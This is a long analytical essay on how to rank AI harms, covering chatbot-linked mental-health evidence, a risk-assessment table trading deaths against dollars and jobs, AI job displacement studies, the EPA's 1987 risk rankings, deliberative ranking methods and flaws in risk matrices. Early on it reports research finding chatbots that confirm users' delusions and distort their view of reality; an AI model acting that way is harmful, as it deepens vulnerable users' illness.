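The most important figure for this calculation is the share of users whom AI makes ill, and nobody has measured it. The best-known numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, some of whom may belong to more than one group.

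These figures count ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Suicidal thinking was common before chatbots existed. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users, and some may have turned to it for help. OpenAI's figures therefore can't supply the 0.1 per cent in the example, even though they are similar in size.

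In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude. They found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. This comes closer to measuring what the AI contributes, because the method looks at how the model responds, for instance whether it confirms a delusion. But it measures only potential, and the researchers could not follow users to find out whether they became ill.

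In surveys, heavy AI users report worse mental health. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) surveyed about 21,000 people and found that daily users had around 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey can't establish whether AI use contributes to depression, depression leads people to use AI more, or something else, such as isolation, leads to both.

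Experiments could separate these explanations, but the existing ones leave the main question open. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so this comparison has the same weakness as a survey. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

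Some chatbots improve people's mental health. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell more among people who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. General-purpose chatbots may not have this benefit, but the result makes it uncertain even whether chatbots help or harm mental health on average. As with lost jobs, a small average benefit could hide severe harm to a minority.

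The most useful experiment would be to pay a random half of a large group of regular users to stop for a few months. Economists did this with Facebook in 2018 and found that four weeks without it made people slightly happier. An experiment of that size would detect mild, common effects but would probably miss rare ones such as psychosis. To detect those, researchers would need medical records from very large numbers of users.

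### Deaths, dollars and jobs in one table

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment address the comparison that the GBD leaves out. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries in which engineers trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. The paper adapts this method for assessing a single AI system. An assessor describes how the system could cause harm, then picks one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

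The severity levels start from deaths. The team multiplied consecutive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it, starting from 21:

- 21, rounded to 20
- 21 × 34 = 714, rounded to 700
- 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270, rounded to 40,000
- 21 × 34 × 55 × 89 ≈ 3.5 million
- 21 × 34 × 55 × 89 × 144 ≈ 500 million

Each result is the top of one level and the bottom of the next, so the steps get larger as the harms get worse. The team argues that this reflects how the effects of AI can cascade through society. However, they chose the starting point to give practical levels, and the evidence on disasters doesn't specifically support using Fibonacci numbers. They then converted the deaths into other harms they considered equally severe. The table gives the threshold at which each level starts, and its last two columns show the implied exchange rates.

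| Level | Deaths | Damage | Out of work for a year or more | Dollars per death | Jobs per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | $10 million | 300 |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | $10 million | 286 |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | $1 million | 300 |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | $10 million | 0.004 |
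| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn enough to live | $800,000 | – |

Two entries look like misprints. The first is the dollar threshold for level 4, which should be $400 billion at $10 million per death. The second is the level 5 threshold of 15,000 jobs, which can't be right because level 4 already requires 12 million. At 300 jobs per death, level 5 would start at about a billion jobs. The dollar figure for level 6 is low because 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to $5,000 trillion, several times the value of everything people own.

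The other rates are very consistent. The price of $10 million per death is close to what American agencies use, and 100 times the price implied by the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe. Dividing it by 300 gives about $33,000 per lost job, roughly a year's pay in a low-wage American job. Wisakanto and colleagues do not explain where the 300 comes from, but counting a lost job as a year of lost wages would give about the same number.

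The table has no row for psychological harm, although the framework's list of hazards includes it. The GBD's weights could be used to add one. If each death counts as 40 lost years of life, level 1 would start at about 100 people with moderate depression for a year, and level 4 at about four million.

When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, estimate again and keep the highest of the well-justified estimates, to avoid underestimating the risk. The summary for each part of the system also gives the highest risk level of any scenario. This is a sensible precaution when deciding whether one system is safe to release, but it would distort a ranking of harms, because the more scenarios assessors write for a harm, the higher its worst score is likely to be. In the earlier example of five experts and a pandemic, keeping the highest estimate would give 50 per cent, about four times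 the mean.

### Is one death as bad as 300 lost jobs?

If a death means 40 lost years of life, then at 300 jobs per death each lost job equals 40 ÷ 300, or 0.133 life years. This is also the disability weight for moderate anxiety, so in the table, a year without work counts as about as bad as a year of moderate anxiety. Many people who have lost a job would find this plausible.

Research on deaths after job loss offers a more direct test. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who lost jobs they had held for years, many in mass layoffs in the early 1980s. Their death rates rose by 50 to 100 per cent in the first year and were still 10 to 15 per cent higher 20 years later. If the higher rate continued, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose between a year and a year and a half of life. If each death counts as 40 lost years of life, 27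 to 40 such job losses would equal one death, and a lost job would count for about ten times as much as it does in the table.

A Swedish study, *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009), found a much smaller effect. It compared people whose workplaces closed in the late 1980s with similar people whose workplaces stayed open. Men's risk of dying rose by 44 per cent over the next four years, while women's overall risk did not rise. If the risk would otherwise have been 0.2 per cent a year, a figure chosen here for illustration, there would be one extra death for about every 280 men who lost their jobs, or about every 570 workers if half were women.

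The table's rate of 300 lies between the Pennsylvanian and Swedish figures, but the evidence is also consistent with much higher or lower rates. Sweden's more generous unemployment benefits may explain part of the difference between the two figures. The Pennsylvanian men had also lost unusually good jobs in a declining region. Programmers or translators whose whole occupation shrinks may be in a similar position, while people who quickly find other work would lose much less.

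Counting mental illness somewhat increases the harm assigned to a lost job. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined several hundred studies and found that 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work. If those extra 18 in every 100 people had mild depression for a year, each lost job would add 0.026 life years of harm, and the added harm from 300 lost jobs would equal about a fifth of a death. Some of the difference existed before the job loss, because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs.

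Unemployment harms more than people's health. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) uses 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives, and on average they did not fully recover even after finding new work. Most of them were not ill, so a count of life years would leave out most of this loss.

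In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths counted as 400,000 life years lost a year. At the table's rate, three million people out of work for a year would be equally bad. The equivalent is 270,000 to 400,000 people at the Pennsylvanian rate and about 5.7 million at the Swedish rate. A panel that published a single score for job loss would hide a range wide enough to change where job loss ranks.

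### How many jobs AI has displaced

The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed and changes quickly. The clearest signs of harm are among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), an Anthropic study, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people.

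Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Their data predate AI systems that can do long tasks on their own, so the findings are weak evidence about later effects.

Direct counts of jobs lost to AI are small so far. US employers named AI as a reason for about 55,000 job cuts announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. If all those people stayed out of work for a year, the harm would equal about 180 deaths and reach level 2 on the table by Wisakanto and colleagues, the same level as a plane crash or a $500 million scam. Most will probably find work sooner. Some employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

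A count of lost jobs leaves out the people Brynjolfsson and colleagues are most worried about. A graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job, so neither layoff announcements nor a table of displaced workers would include them. They may be worse off than a worker who is laid off and finds another job in three months. A panel ranking job loss would need to count years without suitable work, whether or not the person had lost a job.

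### Ranking with the order alone

*AI Harmonics* needs no exchange rates because it uses only a ranking of nine affected groups, from artists up to the general public. The researchers took 816 expert annotations of reported AI incidents, each recording a type of harm and who suffered it. For each type of harm, they calculated the share of annotations that involved each group.

They define their index as the area under a curve. The horizontal axis adds up the groups' shares, starting with the lowest-ranked group, and the vertical axis gives each group's rank divided by nine. The area simplifies to:

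index = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

A type of harm that affects only the general public gets 0.94, one that affects only artists gets 0.06, and one spread evenly over all nine groups gets 0.5. The table shows six of the nine types of harm, with the lowest and highest values each could have if the groups were ordered differently.

| Type of harm | Index | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
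|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The researchers conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. But political harms come first largely because they fall mainly on the general public and the public sector, the two groups the researchers ranked highest. They call their ranking of the groups illustrative. With the least favourable ranking, political harms would get 0.13 and could come last.

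They also tested the ranking by swapping neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, and it hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The top and bottom also stayed the same when they deleted most of the annotations. These are useful checks on small errors, but they barely test larger disagreements, such as the view that harm to vulnerable people is worse than harm to the public sector and the general public, or that harm to workers is worst of all, because a few swaps between neighbours rarely move a group that far.

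The index also treats every step between neighbouring groups as equally large, because it averages ranks. Suppose that one type of harm affects only workers, who are fifth, and another affects artists and the general public equally often. Both types have an average rank of 5, so both score 0.5. If harming the general public is far worse than harming anyone else, the second type should rank higher, but the index can't show this. A median rank would depend only on the order of the groups, but it would produce more ties.

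The index also leaves out how badly each person suffers and how often a type of harm occurs. A misleading political advert that reaches the general public counts for more than the death of a child, who belongs to a vulnerable group. Human rights violations had the most annotations for any single group (40 for vulnerable people and 39 for users), but a type of harm with one annotation could outrank them. Because the index has no unit, a government can't use it to decide how many lost jobs it should accept to prevent one death.

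Better data would solve part of this. MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of each incident in 13 categories, and AI Harmonics explains how to use such ratings in place of the order of groups. The index would then reflect how bad the incidents were instead of who suffered them. It still could not account for a pandemic that AI helps to cause, because no database of past incidents contains one.

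## The US Environmental Protection Agency's four separate lists, and ranking by deliberation

An agency can also compare unlike harms without converting them into one unit. In 1986 Lee Thomas, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, asked about 75 senior managers and staff to compare 31 environmental problems, from indoor radon to oil spills. They made four lists, for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and damage to welfare, and did not merge them. The encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk* explains that "welfare" meant effects such as poor visibility and acid rain damage to statues. The agency published the lists as *Unfinished Business* (1987).

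### How the staff ranked 31 problems

The cancer group collected the agency's existing risk estimates and did no new research. Its members sorted the problems into five categories, then ranked the problems within each category. They ranked 26 problems, identified no cancer risk for three, and left out two to avoid counting the same cancers twice. The table shows part of their list.

| Rank | Problem | Estimated US cancers per year |
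|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Workers' exposure to chemicals | 250, from four of more than 20,000 substances |
| 1 (tied) | Indoor radon | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | 6,000, extrapolated from seven pesticides to 200 |
| 7 | Depletion of the ozone layer | 10,000 extra deaths a year by 2100 |
| 8 | Inactive hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 |
| 13 | Active hazardous waste sites | Probably fewer than 100 |

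The group used judgment as well as numbers to decide the order. Workplace chemicals tied with radon, even though they were estimated to cause only 250 cancers, because the group thought the thousands of unstudied substances would add many more. Ozone depletion would have ranked higher if the group had trusted the projection. An AI panel that treated uncertain projections the same way would rank poorly understood catastrophes lower.

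Several members of the EPA's cancer group were "very uneasy" about numbering the problems, because two or three adjacent problems on the list might be impossible to tell apart. Others thought a numbered list was useful if it came with a clear warning. The group published both the ranks and the broader categories.

Merging the four lists would have required deciding, for example, how many hectares of dead forest are as bad as one case of cancer, which the staff could not determine from their technical knowledge. Global warming's rank would have depended heavily on such judgments, because the cancer group identified no cancer risk from it, while a 1990 review placed it among the worst threats to ecology and welfare.

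RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, still combined the lists by picking out the problems that ranked high on three of them or medium on all four. Common air pollutants such as ozone and soot qualified, although they ranked 22nd for cancer. Because this method counts each list equally, it gives damage to statues the same weight as cancer.

### Spending and public concern

The agency's programmes matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's rankings. In opinion polls, people were very concerned about chemical waste and much less concerned about indoor air pollution, but the cancer group ranked active hazardous waste sites 13th and indoor radon joint first.

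The staff ranked only the risk that remained after existing controls, so the rankings do not prove that the agency was wasting money. Suppose a pollutant would cause 5,000 cancers a year if nobody controlled it, and an expensive programme reduces this to 100. The pollutant would rank low, but ending the programme would bring back 4,900 cancers a year. The 1987 report acknowledged that some problems may have been low-risk because the agency was working on them. The cancer group also warned that its list did not set priorities for regulation, because the list left out other harms, the cost of reducing each risk and the limits of the agency's legal powers.

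People used the rankings to set priorities anyway. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that all ten of the agency's regional offices completed similar studies and that headquarters told them to request money for high-risk areas in their 1994 budgets. According to LSU Law, which hosts a copy of the 1987 report, people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test later used the report as a "cudgel".

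### The 1990 review

In 1989 a new administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to review the rankings. He wanted them to merge cancer with other illness, and ecological damage with welfare, as far as they could. The 39-member committee reported its conclusions in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990).

The committee managed only one of the two mergers. It combined ecology and welfare into a single list with high, medium and low groups, without ranking the problems within each group. For human health, it found no easy way to combine cancer with other illnesses and doubted that the data supported any accurate ranking. It named four problems for which the evidence of high risk was strongest: outdoor air pollution, indoor pollution, drinking water and workers' exposure to chemicals.

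The committee also criticised the 31 categories. The agency had matched them to its laws and programmes, so the list compared pollutants with sources of pollution and with groups of people exposed to it, and left out problems that no programme covered. The committee's own list for ecology and welfare had four problems in the high-risk group: habitat destruction, loss of species, ozone depletion and climate change. The first two had been missing from the 1987 list.

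The committee took almost the opposite view of uncertain threats from the cancer group. It argued that some widespread, long-lasting problems should rank high even when the data are incomplete, and compared early action to an insurance premium. Either approach to uncertainty can change a ranking without new evidence about the harms.

The EPA Science Advisory Board asked whether risks to old people are more or less serious than risks to infants, and concluded that subjective values always will, and should, influence such rankings. That does not mean the values should be those of scientists or officials. The committee noted that public views of risk often reflect ideas of justice and equity, which are hard to quantify. Reilly used the report to open a national debate on whether science should set environmental priorities, and the agency's magazine, EPA Journal (1991), took up that debate.

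A later critique in PLA Notes (2001), a journal about public participation, objected that officials tend to treat public concern as the problem instead of examining the limits of expert risk science. Keeping four lists does not fully answer this objection, because each list still involves value judgments. The cancer group ranked problems mainly by the total number of cancers. People who apply pesticides faced high individual risks, but they were so few that the problem accounted for only about 100 cancers a year and ranked well below radon. Someone who cared most about the people at highest risk would have ranked it higher.

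### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for including other people's values without losing the technical evidence. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, explain that earlier exercises had described risks in widely varying ways, and that nobody had assessed whether their rankings were valid or reproducible. In the version that researchers later used for disasters and terrorism, a session runs as follows:

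1. Participants read a four-page summary sheet on each risk. Every sheet describes the risk by the same attributes, such as deaths per year, deaths in the worst single event, economic damage and how well scientists understand the risk.
2. Each person ranks the risks alone, by overall judgment.
3. Each person orders the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculate a second ranking from this order. Where the two rankings differ, the person considers why and revises their own.
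4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each person makes a final ranking alone and may depart from the group's.

The third step is useful because a mismatch can reveal different kinds of mistake. Suppose someone puts deaths first among the attributes but ranks fraud above a pandemic. They may have overlooked the death toll on the pandemic sheet, or they may care about something the attributes leave out. But the calculated ranking also has a weakness, because it uses the general importance of each attribute instead of swing weights.

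*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. The paper describes the consistency between rankings by overall judgment and rankings by attributes as "reasonably high" for both individuals and groups. Participants often ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most, much as the drug panels did. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of high-variance risks.

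*Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) extended the method to environmental harm. In the study, 23 members of the public used 20 attributes to rank ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county. The table shows how similar participants' individual rankings were at the start and end of several studies.

| What people ranked | Average correlation at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
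| Risks at a school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hazards in a county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Disasters and terrorism, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Disasters and terrorism, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Disasters and terrorism, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The increase in group 2 could be due to chance. Participants were satisfied with their group's ranking, giving it an average rating of 4.76 in the school study and 4.8 in the study of disasters and terrorism, on a scale from 0 to 6.

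As in a Delphi study, people might have converged by learning or by giving in to the group. In a regression predicting each person's final ranking in the county study, the coefficient was 0.84 for the group's ranking and 0.17 for the person's own first ranking. In the study of disasters and terrorism, the coefficients were 0.66 and 0.36. Participants reported that the sessions encouraged different opinions, but people who yield to a group without noticing would probably report the same. An organiser could test the effect of discussion by having a random half of the participants spend the same time rereading the sheets alone. If they converged as much as those who talked, discussion would not explain the convergence.

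### Disasters and terrorist attacks

RAND's *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* applied the method to accidents, disasters and terrorism. Twenty-six members of the public in Pennsylvania and California ranked ten hazards on 17 attributes in autumn 2012, in sessions of five to six hours. The table compares five of the ten hazards.

| Hazard | Average of final individual rankings | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Rank by expected deaths |
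|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 (tied) |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Anthrax attack | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The nuclear explosion is the closest of these hazards to a small chance of mass death from AI, and it divided people most. Some argued that terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon, while others expected them to get one eventually as weapons technology advances. The estimates on the sheet could not resolve this disagreement, because they covered a wider range for this hazard than for any other on the list. After hours of discussion, people's rankings were spread almost evenly from top to bottom, so the average rank of fifth reflects very few people's opinions.

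The sheets listed both the average number of deaths per year and the number in the worst single event, so participants could decide for themselves how much extra weight to give a tail risk. The expected-harm formula sets that weight automatically. Both were among the three attributes that concerned people most. For harms without good numbers, such as psychological damage, the researchers used levels described in words.

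Everyone read the same sheets, so agreement between groups is little evidence that the sheets were right. To write them, the researchers reviewed more than 400 reports and had to choose best estimates from ranges that sometimes covered several orders of magnitude. The participants were volunteers, most of whom had answered online advertisements. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared the method with a nationally representative survey and found that the deliberative rankings were better informed and less biased. This supports having participants read and discuss the risks, but it doesn't make a small group representative of the country.

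The US Department of Homeland Security considered using the deliberative method when it had to identify the most serious cross-border threats, from terrorism to invasive species. In *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, Susel, Lasley and colleagues (2016) objected that a ranking alone does not show how large the risks are, and they extended the method.

The Carnegie Mellon team also thought a ranking alone was not enough. In *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argue that decision-makers need a "thick description" of where participants agreed and disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. For the nuclear explosion, the description would include the fact that participants disagreed about its probability, so an official could commission research on that instead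 of averaging the ranks.

### Rankings that leave some pairs undecided

A panel can also publish a partial ranking, which orders only the pairs of harms that the panel has good grounds to order. Under the strictest test, dominance, one harm ranks above another only if it is at least as bad on every attribute and worse on at least one. This test uses only the order of the harms on each attribute, so the panel doesn't have to decide how much of one attribute offsets another, and renumbering the levels of an ordinal scale without changing their order can't change the result.

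Dominance leaves many pairs undecided. Amartya Sen's intersection approach settles more of them. The panel agrees on which sets of weights are reasonable, ranks the harms under each set, and keeps only the pairwise orderings that all the rankings share.

This invented example uses the three AI harms and their scores from the discussion of drug rankings, and adds fraud and discrimination. Suppose the panel accepts any weights that give each attribute at least 20 per cent. Each of the last three columns shows the totals when a different attribute gets 60 per cent and the other two get 20 per cent each.

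| Harm | Deaths | Lost income | Distress | Most weight on deaths | Most weight on income | Most weight on distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological damage | 5 | 20 | 100 | 27 | 33 | 65 |
| Job loss | 10 | 100 | 40 | 34 | 70 | 46 |
| Mass death | 100 | 10 | 5 | 63 | 27 | 25 |
| Fraud | 5 | 60 | 30 | 21 | 43 | 31 |
| Discrimination | 5 | 10 | 35 | 12 | 14 | 24 |

The panel needs to check only these three extreme sets, because every other acceptable set is a mixture of them. If one harm has a higher total than another in all three columns, it also has a higher total under any mixture.

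Dominance settles three of the ten pairs: job loss is worse than fraud, job loss is worse than discrimination, and psychological damage is worse than discrimination. The range of weights settles two more, because fraud and mass death each have higher totals than discrimination in all three columns. The other five pairs stay undecided. Psychological damage, job loss and mass death can each come first, and fraud can rank above or below either psychological damage or mass death.

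Even the settled pairs depend on choices the panel made earlier. Discrimination comes last partly because the table has no column for violations of rights. If it had one, discrimination might score 100 there, and then neither job loss nor psychological damage would dominate discrimination. Adding attributes generally makes dominance rarer. If attributes were unrelated and there were no ties, the chance that one of two harms dominates the other would be 1 in 4 with three attributes and 1 in 65,536 with 17.

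The facts can be as uncertain as the weights. The scores for mass death are based on a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic. If the chance were one in 10,000, the scores would fall to 10, 1 and 0.5, and discrimination would rank as worse under every acceptable set of weights. A panel that considers both probabilities reasonable should leave this pair undecided too.

### The cost of leaving gaps

A partial ranking may frustrate an official with one budget. In the example, the official can use it to justify dealing with job loss before fraud, if the two cost the same to reduce, but not to justify choosing job loss over psychological damage or mass death. A complete list would put one harm first, but it would depend on a single set of weights, and an official who gave more weight to deaths or distress could reasonably reject the result.

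A panel can give more guidance by reporting how often each harm ranks first. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) develops this idea, using random draws by computer to estimate the share of possible weights under which an option is best. In the example, job loss ranks first under about 56 per cent of the acceptable weights, and psychological damage and mass death under about 22 per cent each. These shares depend on treating all acceptable weights as equally credible and on the panel's 20 per cent minimum, so they are not probabilities that a harm is the worst.

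Combining several people's rankings can leave more pairs undecided. If a panel keeps only the orderings that all its members share, any one member can block an ordering by disagreeing. Other rules have their own problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can always produce a complete group ranking that respects unanimous preferences, compares each pair using only the members' views of that pair, and doesn't simply copy one member's ranking. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* shows that similar results hold even when rankings may leave pairs undecided.

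The high, medium and low groups of 1990 are a compromise between a full ranking and one with gaps. An official can use them to decide which problems to look at first, though the problems within each group are not ranked. But a boundary between groups still needs a justification, since two problems on either side of it may differ less than two within the same group.

Gaps in a ranking also show who is responsible for each choice. If a panel does not rank job loss against mass death and a minister puts mass death first, the public can see that the minister made that choice. If the panel had ranked everything, the minister could say that the experts had made it. The gaps are an advantage only if the minister has to explain the decision, because otherwise lobbying may determine the order.

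As of December 2026, nobody seems to have ranked AI harms by the Carnegie Mellon method or published a partial ranking of them. The existing surveys would be hard to convert, because the Delphi panel and the World Economic Forum's respondents gave each risk a single severity rating instead of rating deaths, income and distress separately. Earlier deliberative studies asked people to rank six to 14 hazards at a time, because longer lists become confusing. A panel would therefore also have to divide the Delphi study's 24 risks into smaller sets or combine some of them.

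## From a ranking to safety priorities: developers and regulators that treat catastrophic risk separately

Even with a correct ranking of AI harms by size, an official deciding where to spend first also needs to know how much of each harm a given sum would prevent. Suppose one harm has a size of 100 and another a size of 40 on the same scale, and the same sum would remove either 1 per cent of the larger harm or 10 per cent of the smaller one. Spending it on the smaller harm would prevent 4 units of harm, compared with 1 unit for the larger.

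benefit = size of the harm × share that one unit of money removes

The benefit is 1 for the larger harm and 4 for the smaller one, so the official should start with the smaller.

The advantage shrinks as spending continues, because the easiest improvements usually come first. The table shows what an official with 14 units to spend could achieve if each further unit removed the same share of what remained.

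| Way of dividing the money | Units on the larger harm | Units on the smaller harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the larger harm | 14 | 0 | 13.1 |
| In proportion to size | 10 | 4 | 23.3 |
| Wherever the next unit prevents most | 0 | 14 | 30.8 |

The official would do more good by spending the 15th unit on the larger harm. In this example, dividing the money in proportion to the size of each harm prevents about three-quarters of the harm that the same money could prevent. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as recommending proportional division.

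The 2026 Delphi study can't supply the missing number because it did not cover how well mitigations work. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study on that. They also point out that a catastrophic risk nobody knows how to mitigate may call for something other than spending, such as restricting the use of AI systems or pausing their development.

Some measures reduce several harms at once. Saeri and colleagues give the examples of securing an AI model against theft and filtering its inputs and outputs. Suppose such a measure reduces each of six harms of size 20 by 5 per cent. It prevents 6 units of harm in total, more than either option above, although none of the six harms would rank first or second. An official would therefore do better to list the available measures, with their costs and all their effects, than to list the harms.

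### When priority scores mislead

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the British government uses one in its National Risk Register to compare threats from pandemics to cyberattacks.

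In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. When likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones unlikely, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

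For example, suppose a matrix has two levels of likelihood, divided at 50 per cent, and two levels of damage, divided at $50 million. A risk is rated low if both its likelihood and its damage are on the lower level, high if both are on the upper level, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Chance | Damage | Rating | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
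| B | 20% | $55 million | Medium | $11 million |
| C | 35% | $40 million | Low | $14 million |
| D | 55% | $20 million | Medium | $11 million |

C has the highest expected damage but the lowest rating. An official choosing between C and one of the others would be right half the time by tossing a coin, but always wrong by following the matrix. AI harms roughly follow this pattern, because mild distress is common and mass death is unlikely.

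Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a risk matrix is consistent with the underlying numbers only if its design meets certain conditions. One is that every risk with the top rating must have a higher expected harm than every risk with the bottom rating. If the lowest level of likelihood runs from zero to 20 per cent, it includes chances of one in a billion, for which the expected harm is close to zero, so no cell on that level can have the top rating, however severe the harm. A designer who wants to give a 1 per cent chance of mass death the top rating must either break the condition or set a minimum likelihood for the lowest level.

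Practitioners have defended the matrix, though one of them, Julian Talbot (2018), accepts that it has many limitations and can give inexperienced or biased users misleading ratings. In a later reply, Talbot objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example and that the article does not properly describe the levels of likelihood. Better descriptions would help users agree on which cell a risk belongs in, but they would not help with C, because everyone in the example already knows the exact chance and damage.

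Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, advises companies to stop debating whether a probability deserves a 3 or a 4, and to spend the time working out how accidents could happen and whether the critical controls are reliable. Companies can then prioritize the controls instead of the risks.

Replacing the grid with a calculation solves only part of the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated budgets allocated by simple formulas such as probability times impact. Some achieved as little as 60 per cent of the risk reduction possible for the same money. Ranking projects by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 per cent, except with very small budgets. The simulations assumed that no project affected the benefits of another, which favours any method that scores projects one at a time.

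Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, considers projects that tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose two programmes both depend on the same filters to stop AI models from helping with weapons. The filters have a 50 per cent chance of holding, and each programme saves 100 lives if they do. A third programme stockpiles protective equipment and has an independent 50 per cent chance of saving 90 lives. The expected numbers of lives saved are 50, 50 and 45, so an official who can afford two programmes and follows the ranking will fund both filter programmes, with a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. Replacing one of them with the stockpile lowers the expected number of lives saved by five but reduces that chance to 25 per cent.

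The same thing could easily happen with the Delphi ranking, because its top three risks overlap. Someone who funded work on each might be funding the same safeguards three times.

### Is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe intolerable?

Laws and safety rules often use a limit instead of a ranking. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would probably make mitigation mandatory. They cite two sources for this claim, both on the safety of American dams. Elsewhere they call the 10 per cent mark "not an objective threshold", only a convenient level for comparing the 24 risks.

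The first is the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). The bureau is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States. Its engineers estimate how likely each one is to fail and how many people would die if it did, then compare the result with a line on a chart.

| Deaths if the dam fails | Annual chance of failure at the line |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
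| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million |

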